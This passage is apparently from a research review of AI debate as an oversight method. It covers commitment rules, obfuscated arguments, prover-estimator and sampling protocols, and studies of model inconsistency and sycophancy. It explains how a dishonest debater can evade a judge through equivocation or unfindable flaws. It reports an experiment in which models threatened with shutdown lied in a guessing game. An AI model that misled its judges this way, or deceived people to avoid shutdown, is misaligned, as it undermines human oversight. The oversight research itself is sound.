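In practice, a hash works like a disclosed commitment rather than a sealed one, even though it hides the state behind it. The honest machine has run the program and has the correct hash for every step, so a mismatch shows where its opponent went wrong.

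### Disputes on blockchains

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it. A party that reports a result must put up a deposit, which it loses if the result proves false. Under the network's original dispute rules, described in *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), each party committed only to the final state. It revealed the states in between one at a time, as the parties repeatedly halved the disputed computation.

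That let a dishonest party back the correct result and then deliberately defend it badly by giving a false intermediate state. Honest parties could not rely on anyone else's defence, so each had to put up its own money. Attackers could also stall by losing to each other as slowly as possible. Ten of them could hold up a result for about twenty challenge periods, each lasting a week or more. Arbitrum therefore let only a short list of reputable parties take part.

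Under the BoLD rules, each party starts by committing to the whole history of the computation with a Merkle tree, so only one midpoint fits each claim. If the opening commitment is correct, every later move that fits it is also correct, and any honest party can take over a defence that a stranger began. Disputes end within two challenge periods, however many attackers there are. Arbitrum moved its main network to these rules in February 2025.

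An AI debate protocol can similarly fix only the conclusion or the whole argument. A debater that commits only to the answer "Alaska" can still change its reasons for going there.

### When honest machines disagree

Refereed delegation assumes that two honest machines always reach exactly the same state, which is often false for AI models. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, so honest machines can produce different hashes.

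*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by forcing every machine to do arithmetic in the same order. The system settles disputes about training or running a model. The referee first finds the training step at which two providers diverged, then the single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. It reruns only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. But fixing the order made a model with a billion parameters about 60% slower on one chip, and training the same model on a smaller chip took more than four times as long.

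*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts results that differ slightly. It measures how much each operation normally varies between chips and allows a dispute only over larger differences. This slowed an eight-billion-parameter model by 0.3%. But a cheat can hide small changes within the tolerance. With only the worst-case limits on rounding error, up to 2.4% of the paper's attacks on that model succeeded. None succeeded against the tighter measured limits, but applying those limits to the disputed operation takes a vote by a committee with an honest majority, so somebody still has to judge the close cases.

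Cryptographic proofs can also hold a provider to its model, without a second machine. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing such a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances on proofs that would let a provider commit to a model and then show that each response came from it. In a debate between systems from rival companies, such proofs could show that an answer in cross-examination came from the opponent's model, but not what the answer meant.

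### Why words are harder to fix

Publishing a hash of the sentence "the displacement of the iceberg increases" would prevent a debater from changing its wording later, but the dishonest debater in OpenAI's trials did not need to change the wording to shift the claim.

Comparing hashes finds disagreements between machines because each state has one exact content. The comparison fails for sentences. Two honest debaters would describe the same iceberg in different words, so their hashes would differ although they agreed. The hashes would also miss a disagreement if both debaters accepted the same sentence but meant different things by it.

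The last step is different too. The referee can rerun step 700 because everyone accepts an exact rule for getting from one state to the next. Nobody has such a rule for deciding whether "the water spills over" follows from a claim about displacement. The judge has to decide that by understanding the sentences, and this is where equivocation misleads the judge.

### A false argument that never shifts

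After OpenAI's team introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity, it ran into a problem that binding a debater to its claims cannot solve. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (December 2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate.

The simplest example is a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick calculation can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors. For numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find the factors.

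A small number shows how the argument works. Alice falsely claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, because 90 × 90 is already more than 8,051. Alice therefore makes two claims:

1. No number from 2 to 44 divides 8,051.
2. No number from 45 to 89 divides 8,051.

The second is false, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. Bob can find this out by trying the numbers, and then he wins.

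Now suppose the number has 617 digits, like the one Barnes and Christiano used. Bob can still show that it is not prime, so he knows that one of Alice's two claims is false, but he does not know which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again, and he has to guess again. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 1,024 halvings, as many as the steps in the earlier program. If Bob guesses wrong once, he ends up in a range where Alice's claim is true.

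Alice never changes a claim here, and her terms are clear. Cross-examining an earlier copy of her would produce the same two claims. In refereed delegation, the honest machine can check every state against its own run. Bob has no record to check Alice's list of ranges against, because he knows that the number is not prime for an unrelated reason.

A judge might simply distrust long arguments about factors, and Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble in practice. They worried more about their physics debates. For every question they studied, they could build a false argument that looked much like an honest one. The dishonest debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then treats the sub-claim as established and repeats the process until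 it has assumed enough to prove its answer.

Rejecting every argument of this kind would also reject honest ones. The team wrote out two honest arguments, and less than half of each took around thirty claims. Suppose an honest argument has 100 necessary steps and a dishonest one has 99 sound steps and one flaw. A judge who checks five steps at random finds the flaw 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the two arguments look alike, because in both one side says every step holds and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere.

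Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that it can be wrong only if it contains many flaws. Both main responses to the problem rely on robust arguments.

### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is. The debate runs as follows:

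1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. A random draw from these probabilities settles, for scoring only, which sub-claims are true and so whether the main claim holds.
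4. The draw counts as 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it does not. Alice gains the difference between this and Bob's earlier figure if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob's score is the reverse.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the draw.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of the 617-digit number into ten ranges that seem equally likely to contain the smaller factor. Bob says the number is certainly not prime and exactly one range contains that factor, so each of Alice's ten denials is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks a range and says 90% is too low. If she cannot tell which range contains the factor, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her false argument gains her nothing on average, even though Bob never finds the factor.

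Alice also receives a small payment at the start if her answer matches a draw from Bob's first estimate, so she does better to say truthfully that the number is not prime.

The guarantee depends on fixing several moves in order. Alice has to name a direction before she sees Bob's next set of probabilities. If she could name it after the draw, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and 0.9 once in ten, an average of 0.18 for a worthless argument. Bob's figures also have to stay fixed, because if he could revise an earlier figure to fit his later ones, an honest Alice could never profit from his inconsistency.

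Bob may still change his mind, but he pays when Alice predicts the direction of the change. This resembles a fee for amendments that rises with each round. The fee goes to Alice, but she gains nothing from baseless challenges because she loses money when she predicts wrongly.

The last round includes a form of cross-examination, in which a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the human judgment. The proof depends on this because Alice could otherwise tailor the evidence to the path the debate had taken.

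### What stability requires

Bob's freedom to be unsure could also let him reject true claims. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 necessary steps. Bob says that it is certainly wrong, that exactly one step contains the mistake, and that each step is therefore 99% likely to be sound. These figures are consistent, so he receives no penalty yet. Alice then picks a step, which is sound. Bob's estimate was off by only one percentage point, so he receives almost no penalty for denying a true claim. An honest Bob would give the same figures for a false argument with one hidden flaw, so the scoring cannot distinguish the two cases.

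Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, which they measure with a number ρ (rho). If the chance of error on each sub-claim is at most ε, the chance of error on the conclusion must be at most ρ × ε, however the errors combine. An argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error on each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

A conclusion that rests on a clear majority is much more stable. Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it support it, and 66 of them do. To say that the claim is certainly false, Bob must suppose that at least 17 of the 66 do not support it. His figure for at least one paper must then be wrong by at least 17/66, or about 26 percentage points. Here ρ is just under 4. If each round counts four times as much as the one before, a 26-point error in the next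 round counts against Bob at least as much as being completely wrong in this one, so he gains nothing by delaying the moment when Alice catches him.

The definition above comes from the paper's July 2026 revision. The first version defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but an honest Bob does not need stability to defeat a false argument. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, she loses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats this as the debate returning no answer, which is safe but not useful if it happens often. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical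 sub-claims and keeping this kind of debate for messier evidence.

The proof also leaves developers to find a suitable Bob by training. It shows that one exists for any given Alice, but it constructs him using the true answers. The bound on his work grows roughly eightfold with each extra sub-claim, which is manageable for three or four sub-claims but impossible for 99. Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee covers Alice's average over many questions, so she can still be wrong about some.

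### Drawing a sub-claim at random

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 works for the same stable arguments but requires less of Bob. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and commits to an answer for each. If her answers do not yield her conclusion, she loses at once. Bob then measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, using its fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. If this exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob draws a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. Alice must defend the answer she gave for it, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

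Suppose Alice falsely says that 66 of the 99 papers support the method, when fewer than 50 do. At least 17 of her 66 answers must then be false. Bob doesn't have to know which, because if he draws one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of hitting a false one. If each sub-claim needs breaking down further, the chances at each level are multiplied together. The table assumes five levels of equally sensitive argument.

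| Papers Alice says support her, of 99 | Errors needed to overturn her claim | ρ | Least chance of drawing an error at one level | Debates per expected catch, five levels, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 30 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 880 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 65,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 310 million |

Under a limit of 4, Alice could use either of the first two arguments but would lose immediately with the others, even if her claim were true.

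All of this depends on Alice committing to each answer before the draw. If she had committed only to the total of 66, she could say that any paper Bob drew that did not support her was one of the other 33, and he would never catch her. The dishonest prime-counter moves her error to the unexamined half in the same way. The draw must also be unpredictable, or Alice could put her false answers where she knew Bob would not look.

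Because Alice's answers are fixed, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, the best choice whatever the other side does. An Alice with a true claim and a stable argument can answer every sub-claim correctly, and then no draw can hurt her. Bob samples the same way against every Alice and doesn't need to predict how she lies. The guarantee holds for each question, unlike that of prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable as a result, but they report no experiments.

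A dishonest Alice still survives most single debates. With ρ at 4 and five levels, Bob is guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her in each debate, so it takes about 4,700 debates to catch her with 99% probability. The proof treats the final human judgments as correct. If the judge rejected one true sub-claim in a thousand at random, an honest Alice would also lose at least one of those 4,700 debates about 99% of the time. Developers could instead count how often Alice loses, because a liar would lose about twice as often as an honest Alice, but telling the two apart with 99% reliability would take about 33,000 debates. No person could judge that many for one question, so developers would need a model that imitates human judgment.

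### A cost that no commitment rule removes

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Their lower bound is Ω(ρᵈ) queries, meaning at least some fixed fraction of ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels and a query is one question put to human judgment. If ρ is 4 at each of five levels, any method that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × 4⁵, or about 820, queries.

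The reason is that the decisive errors can sit in a very small share of the final questions. For any method that asks fewer questions than this, there is some set of human answers that would overturn the conclusion but that the method would probably miss. The method would therefore often give the same verdict on a true claim and a false one.

The bound holds even if Bob is honest and he and the judge can see every sub-claim in the argument from the start. Stricter commitment rules can stop Alice from moving an error, but someone still has to find it, so the rules cannot lower the bound.

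Li and colleagues treat human judgment as a black box that debaters and judges can learn about only by asking questions. If Bob already knows which sub-claim a person would reject, he can point straight to it, as in the debate about counting primes. The bound applies when he doesn't know this. Li and colleagues think knowledge of how people judge might offer a way around the bound, but they doubt that the standard mathematical techniques for using the inner workings of a black box would work on people.

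Like doubly-efficient debate, both protocols assume that every sub-claim is definitely true or false, so neither deals with equivocation. Suppose Bob draws a paper that found a small benefit which could easily be due to chance. Alice says that the paper "supports" the method because it found a benefit. In that sense her answer is true, but a majority of such papers would not justify the method. If "supports" means strong evidence, a majority would justify the method, but her answer about this paper is false. Alice fixed her 66 answers before the draw but not the meaning of "supports", so Bob would have to get her to define it before he drew a paper.

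## Do language models keep to their claims, and does holding them to claims help a judge?

Binding a debater to its claims helps a judge most if staying consistent is harder for a liar than for an honest debater. Chris Sanchirico, a law professor, argued in *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error* (2004) that courts rely on this difference. Under cross-examination, a truthful witness mostly has to remember what happened, while a lying witness has to invent an answer and check it against everything she has already said and everything the lawyer may know, before her pause looks suspicious. Courts therefore benefit from the limits of human memory and attention, and also from the notes people keep to make up for those limits, because the notes become evidence.

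In *Complex Questionnaires* (2014), Glazer and Rubinstein show how an official could exploit such limits. The official wants to grant a request only to applicants who qualify. Applicants who would lie can notice simple patterns in the forms that succeed, but not complicated patterns. Honest applicants don't need to find a pattern because they answer truthfully. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a complex enough questionnaire lets the official treat honest applicants correctly and reject nearly all the liars.

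For example, suppose a form has ten yes-or-no questions, and a qualified applicant's true answers always include an even number of yeses. Any nine of the answers look random, so a cheat who compares answers two or three at a time finds no pattern. Random answers pass half the time. With ten separate groups of questions like this, they pass about once in a thousand tries. But a computer program could work out all ten patterns from a few hundred successful forms.

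### What exact recall changes

A language model can reread the whole transcript before each answer, so it can keep track of its own inventions with very little effort. That removes much of the difference Sanchirico described. But a false claim also has consequences that aren't in the transcript yet. Suppose a debater claims that 17 × 24 is 418, when it is 408. If its opponent asks for 17 × 12, the consistent answer is 209. If the opponent then asks for 17 × 6, the consistent answer is 104.5, which can't be the product of two whole numbers. Perfect recall doesn't help, because the contradiction follows from the false claim itself. An honest debater just calculates each answer, and the answers agree without further effort.

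Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, base the case for debate on the same premise, that keeping up a consistent deception is harder than exposing one. The premise is plausible for facts but much weaker for definitions. No fact settles whether "the iceberg" includes the air trapped inside it. An honest debater will answer that question consistently only if it decided what the phrase meant when it wrote it, and experiments with guessing games suggest that models often leave such things undecided.

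### Choices that a model never made

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that a chatbot in the first role generates answers that fit the conversation so far, without choosing an object in advance. When the guesser gives up, the chatbot generates an object that fits those answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object.

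The reason is that a standard chat model carries nothing from one turn to the next except the text of the conversation. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that such a model cannot be faithful to a secret that the text does not contain. Suppose the conversation so far fits both a cat and a dog, and the player asks whether the secret animal barks. The two secrets require opposite answers, but the model receives the same text in both cases, so it has the same chance of answering yes.

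Baldelli and colleagues tested this by copying a conversation partway through. They asked one copy to reveal its secret and asked other copies whether each remaining possibility was the secret. A model passed if its copies said yes to the revealed secret and no to everything else. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, but models given private notes that lasted between turns answered consistently. Many systems discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, though some newer ones keep it.

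How often a model changes its supposed choice depends on the model and the game. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models pick one of ten numbers, then asked a separate copy of the model after every turn which number it was. GPT-4o's pick changed at 43% of turns, and at 23% when the options were named things instead of numbers. Every model changed its pick at least once in nearly every game, even though random sampling was turned off for most models. Training a smaller model to stay close to its first pick cut the changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but the model still changed its pick at least once in 95% of games.

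These are mostly older models, but the problem persists in current products. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games in which ChatGPT's voice mode had to choose a secret five-digit number and score guesses. Its scores contradicted each other in all five games, by the seventh guess at the latest. In one game, its first six scores left only one possible number, 73685, but when the researchers guessed it, ChatGPT said that two digits were right. In four of the games, when they gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT named one that contradicted at least four of its scores. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten the number. Five games on one account are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect from the proof.

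Their simulations matter more for debate. Games against a program with a real secret number took 5.92 guesses on average. So did games against a second program, which had no secret number but always gave a score that fit at least one remaining number. A third program also had no secret, but it always chose the score that kept the most numbers possible, which raised the average to 8.37 guesses. Neither program without a secret ever contradicted itself, so a transcript free of contradictions doesn't prove that a player committed to anything. A debater that keeps every sentence compatible with several meanings until it sees which one it needs is using the third program's strategy.

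This also affects what an opponent learns by questioning an earlier copy of a debater. When the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, it may be choosing that meaning only when asked. The answer is still useful, because the opponent gets it before deciding what to attack. But two copies of an honest debater may choose differently. If a model would pick one meaning 80% of the time and another 20%, two independent copies disagree in 32% of cases. Asking the debater to write its definition next to the original claim avoids most of these disagreements, because every later copy can read the definition.

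Results were very different in an experiment where models did write their choices down. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) had three models state their chosen object in a separate field at every turn of a guessing game. The researchers then copied the conversation and asked each copy about one of the remaining objects. Under neutral instructions, no model denied all of them. When told that losing meant shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. The choice was in the record, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The test would miss a model that said yes to two objects, but the results suggest that a contradiction is much better evidence about honesty when the original commitment is in writing.

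### Answers that change under challenge

Models also often abandon their answer to the main question, even though a debater's answer is always in the transcript. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned the smallest share of its correct answers, 17.5%, while GPT-5.1 abandoned 23% and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97%. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to sway.

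They also told each model that it had written the wrong argument itself in an earlier session, which made every model more likely to switch, by seven percentage points on average and by 19 for one of them. An opponent could therefore talk an honest debater out of a right answer by misreporting what the debater had said before, so a program should check any quotation from earlier in the debate.

Some models abandon correct answers without being given any argument. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" reduced one model's correct answers from 133 to 67 but raised another's from 169 to 174. The second model dropped two right answers and corrected seven wrong ones, so its changes were usually improvements. Changes were usually for the worse in the two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), which under pushback abandoned 42% and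 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. If half of such a model's answers were right at the start, at most about 35% would be right afterwards.

These studies don't separate the effect of the challenge from the changes a model would have made anyway. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separates them by replaying the same conversations with and without the challenging line, about 760,000 times across eleven recent models. Its results suggest that no single number can describe how firmly a model holds its ground, because that depends on the kind of challenge. On 240 moral scenarios, GPT-5 mini's answers moved 38 percentage points more when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently than when there was no challenge, but only 5 points more when a user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed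 the reverse pattern, moving 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the dispute, while Claude Opus 5 barely moved.

The effects were about 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers were already split than on those it always answered the same way. When the recorded answer was one the model seldom gave, it tended to return to its usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. A debater that happens to open with an unusual answer may therefore look evasive later when it is only returning to its usual one.

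Huang and Zhang found that seeing an earlier answer makes a model more likely to repeat it. On questions where a model sometimes gave a minority answer, it changed a recorded answer about half as often as it would have when answering afresh, and about 40% as often if the record also gave reasons. But the reasons reduced the effect of a confident opposing opinion by only about three points. In arithmetic problems, a written derivation could make a model keep a wrong answer as well as a right one. Requiring debaters to state their grounds should therefore make their positions steadier, but not necessarily more accurate.

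Debates can also get worse as they go on. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this "problem drift" and measure it by how much the group's answer worsens from turn to turn. They found it in 76–89% of discussions on open-ended writing tasks but in only 7–21% of those on difficult, well-defined ones. Because they measured answer quality, their results don't show how often the debaters changed the subject. Still, drift was most common on open-ended tasks, for which people most want debate.

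### What a change says about honesty

If honest debaters often change their answers, a judge can learn little from a change about who is lying. Suppose an honest debater faces a dishonest one that changes its answer in 60% of debates, and the judge sees that exactly one of them has changed. The table shows the probability that the debater that changed is the dishonest one. The calculation uses rates from the experiments above for the honest debater and assumes that the two debaters change independently.

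| How often the honest debater changes a right answer | Where the rate comes from | Chance that the side that changed is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The steadier model asked "Are you sure?" | 99% |
| 23% | GPT-5.1 shown an argument for a wrong answer | 83% |
| 43% | One of the two small models under pushback | 66% |
| 97% | Llama 3.1 8B shown an argument for a wrong answer | 4% |

Nobody told the models in those experiments to defend a position, and debaters told to do so would probably change their answers less often. The rate for dishonest debaters is an assumption, and training would lower it, because a dishonest debater that loses reward whenever it changes its answer will learn to keep the same one. If dishonest debaters change in only 10% of debates and honest ones in 23%, then when only one side changes, it is the honest one about 73% of the time. A judge who treated changes as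 a sign of lying would be right less than half the time in those debates. Developers would have to keep measuring both rates during training.

### Experiments that fix the debaters' positions

In their October 2026 comparison of human and model judges, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 play both debaters and held each to its general stance, even when that conflicted with the model's knowledge. One debater, for example, had to maintain that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The instructions also forbade conceding, so they ruled out honest correction as well as evasion.

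The study had 507 human participants across all its conditions. After reading a debate, 15 more of the 92 judges were correct than before, for a final accuracy of 57.6%. In the group that heard from a single adviser, 39 of 80 (48.8%) were correct at the end. The difference of about 9 points between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, so the evidence that judges improved after reading a debate is stronger than the evidence that debate works better than a single adviser.

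The model judges varied much more. Without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance. Because each side had argued from one general belief, Carro and colleagues could test whether people who read a debate about one claim did better on a related one. These readers got 58% of the related claims right, which was not clearly above chance. None of these comparisons varied the rule about keeping to one stance.

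Rahman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on disputed claims about COVID-19, with GPT-4o arguing for assigned answers. Across 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, human judges reached 70% accuracy after a debate and 60% after hearing one adviser. Judges could ask questions in both settings, and advisers and debaters both had to defend a fixed position. The ten-point gap is therefore good evidence that having an opponent helps judges, but it is not evidence of how strictly either side should be held to its words.

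In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. Before the debates, the researchers dropped every question on which any model changed its view when the wording changed. This removed 155 of the original 300 questions.

On the remaining 145, debaters won more often when they defended the view they already favoured. Yet when another model compared the written arguments directly, it rated those that went against a debater's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. If a model's own views are usually right, assigning positions at random helps the judge, because the side arguing for the wrong answer will be less persuasive, but it misleads the judge when the model is mistaken. Letting debaters choose their positions has a different problem,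 because models told the judge's supposed opinions tended to choose the side the judge would like over the one they had favoured.

Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its position instead of assigning one, but it had to agree or disagree with the proposed answer before either side made a speech. They tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. For the three pairings of models that benefited, the judge's score (an average that weighs right and wrong answers equally) was 7 to 16 points higher than when the judge heard only the proposer. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points. The comparison again adds a critic and a fixed stance together, so it can't separate their effects. Since the later speeches added so little, the ban on switching sides probably had little effect in these debates.

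### The Grounded Debate Protocol

The format closest to a court's rule on amendments comes from Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, published in June. Three copies of a model answer a medical question separately, read each other's answers, and answer again. The majority wins, and there is no judge. Their Grounded Debate Protocol adds three labelled fields:

- **Claim**, a single statement that could turn out to be false
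- **Ground**, a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim
- **Stance**, used only in the second round, which says whether the model agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim by another model, and why

The instructions also allow a model to change its answer only if it has seen a more compelling ground or found a factual error in its own reasoning. This rule resembles Posner's test in *Harbor* but is more lenient toward honest mistakes, because it lets the model change its answer over an error it could have found earlier.

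Wang and Yang tested the protocol on 500 questions from a medical licensing benchmark and 499 from a broader set. On the licensing questions, one round of ordinary debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2%. After debate under the new protocol, the share was 0.4%. Models that agreed on an answer also gave more similar reasons for it under the new protocol, scoring 0.91 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.79 after ordinary debate.

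Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on both sets of questions with one model, and by 6 points with another model that answered 100 questions, though each drop could be due to chance. Steadier and better-aligned reasoning therefore does not guarantee better answers. The experiment had no judge, so it doesn't show whether a judge would find such debates easier to decide.

The protocol also changed several things at once. Wang and Yang could partly separate their effects, because the models wrote claims and grounds before the debate and added stances only during it. The claims and grounds alone improved the agreement between the models' reasons by 0.62 standard deviations, and the debate round added 1.51. But that round introduced both the stances and the restriction on changing answers, so the results don't show how much the restriction contributed.

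One finding does support requiring definite claims. An automatic checker flagged contradictions in 9.8% of the matched reasoning steps after a grounded debate on the licensing questions, compared with 3.5% after an ordinary one. Part of this gap arises because the checker examined only models that agreed, and models disagreed on more of the hard questions after ordinary debate. Wang and Yang also think the labelled fields expose contradictions that vague prose would hide, which would help a debater looking for something to attack.

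### A case for letting debaters concede

Fixed positions can also make debates worse. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models that looked for errors in another model's work. When the two had to defend opposite verdicts, the judge scored 14 to 45 points below the pair's better model working alone in four of the six pairs. The debaters misdescribed the task's requirements and made overconfident claims to win.

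Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which debaters face no penalty for what they say and care only about the verdict. One stable outcome is that both sides say the same things whatever the truth is, so a sensible judge ignores them. Better outcomes may also exist, but competition alone doesn't guarantee one. A penalty for abandoning a claim would give debaters' words consequences, but only when the claim is definite enough for someone to notice a departure from it.

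Their own remedy is to instruct debaters to accept the other side's correct points and supply any missing evidence. It did better than both competitive debate and a format in which the models sought agreement. But it also includes a program that checks quotations word for word, a requirement that debaters point out possible weaknesses in their own claims, and statements of confidence, so the improvement might come from the quotation check, for example, rather than the freedom to concede. The debaters were also instructed to cooperate, and a model trained to win might not follow that instruction.

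### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary only the commitment rule. The nearest ones add an opponent, a new format or a new goal at the same time. A direct test would keep the questions, models, judge, number of turns and word limits the same, and would compare three versions of the debate:

1. Debaters argue as usual, with no special rule about definitions.
2. Debaters define their key terms in their opening statements, but may depart from the definitions later.
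3. Debaters define their key terms in the same way, and the judge disregards any later argument that relies on a different meaning, unless the debater has openly corrected the definition and given a good reason.

The middle version is needed because a definition may help the judge just by making the argument clearer. The difference between the first two versions would measure that benefit, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of binding the debaters. A fourth version could hide the definitions from the opponent until after the attack, to test whether disclosure matters as much as it does in the timing game.

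The questions would need known answers and terms with several reasonable meanings, like the physics puzzles in OpenAI's 2019 trials. The researchers should also plant small mistakes in some honest opening statements. Otherwise they could find that a rule stops evasion but miss that it also makes honest debaters lose whenever they correct themselves.

Researchers could learn how current models behave under each rule by simply instructing them to follow it. To learn whether dishonest debaters adapt, for instance by writing vaguer definitions, researchers would have to train separate debaters under each version. Detecting a rise in the judge's accuracy from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 independent debates per version, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take about 290. Model judges could decide that many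 debates cheaply, but they have responded to debate so differently from people, and from each other, that at least part of the experiment would need human judges.

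## Which commitment rules would suit AI debate and similar oversight?

Testing commitment rules on AI debaters requires rules precise enough for a program to apply. Argumentation researchers have a notation for such rules. It goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who in 1970 proposed keeping a public list, or commitment store, of what each speaker has asserted or conceded.

### Commitment stores and retraction

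Effect rules say how each move changes a store. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, lists the ones that most systems share:

| Move | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|
| claim p | Adds p |
| why p? | No change |
| p since q | Adds q, and in some systems also "if q, then p" |
| concede p | Adds p, which the opponent had said |
| retract p | Removes p |

The commitment store contains only what a speaker has said in public. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence although he knows he is guilty. Recording only public statements suits AI debate because a judge can hold a model to what it has said without knowing what it believes.

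Systems differ in how they treat claims that nobody challenges. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes a system for experts who work together, in which any statement left unchallenged at the end counts as agreed unless it conflicts with another. That would be a poor rule for opponents with 250 characters each, because a dishonest debater could make more claims than the other side had room to deny.

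Hamblin's own system let speakers withdraw statements endlessly. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that this takes away commitments an opponent was counting on to build a case. But he adds that someone who never retracts anything, even against a convincing argument, is hardly reasonable either. To solve this, he and Douglas Walton developed rules for what a speaker may retract and which other commitments must be retracted with it.

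For example, Peter says the good skating weather will last, because John told him the almanac says so. If Peter stops relying on the almanac, he also drops what John told him, since that mattered only if the almanac was right. He keeps his forecast and can look for another reason. If he had already given a separate reason, such as a weather report, he would keep that too.

Krabbe also distinguishes assertions, which a speaker must defend when challenged, from concessions, which only let the opponent use a statement. A debater can therefore concede a minor point without having to prove it.

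He wants retraction to be "just a bit costly", and he suggests placing short, strict debates inside a lenient one. Nobody may retract anything during a strict debate. The loser has to accept the result, and can reject it later only by also retracting one of the concessions that led to it.

### Kovařík and Carey's case for effect rules

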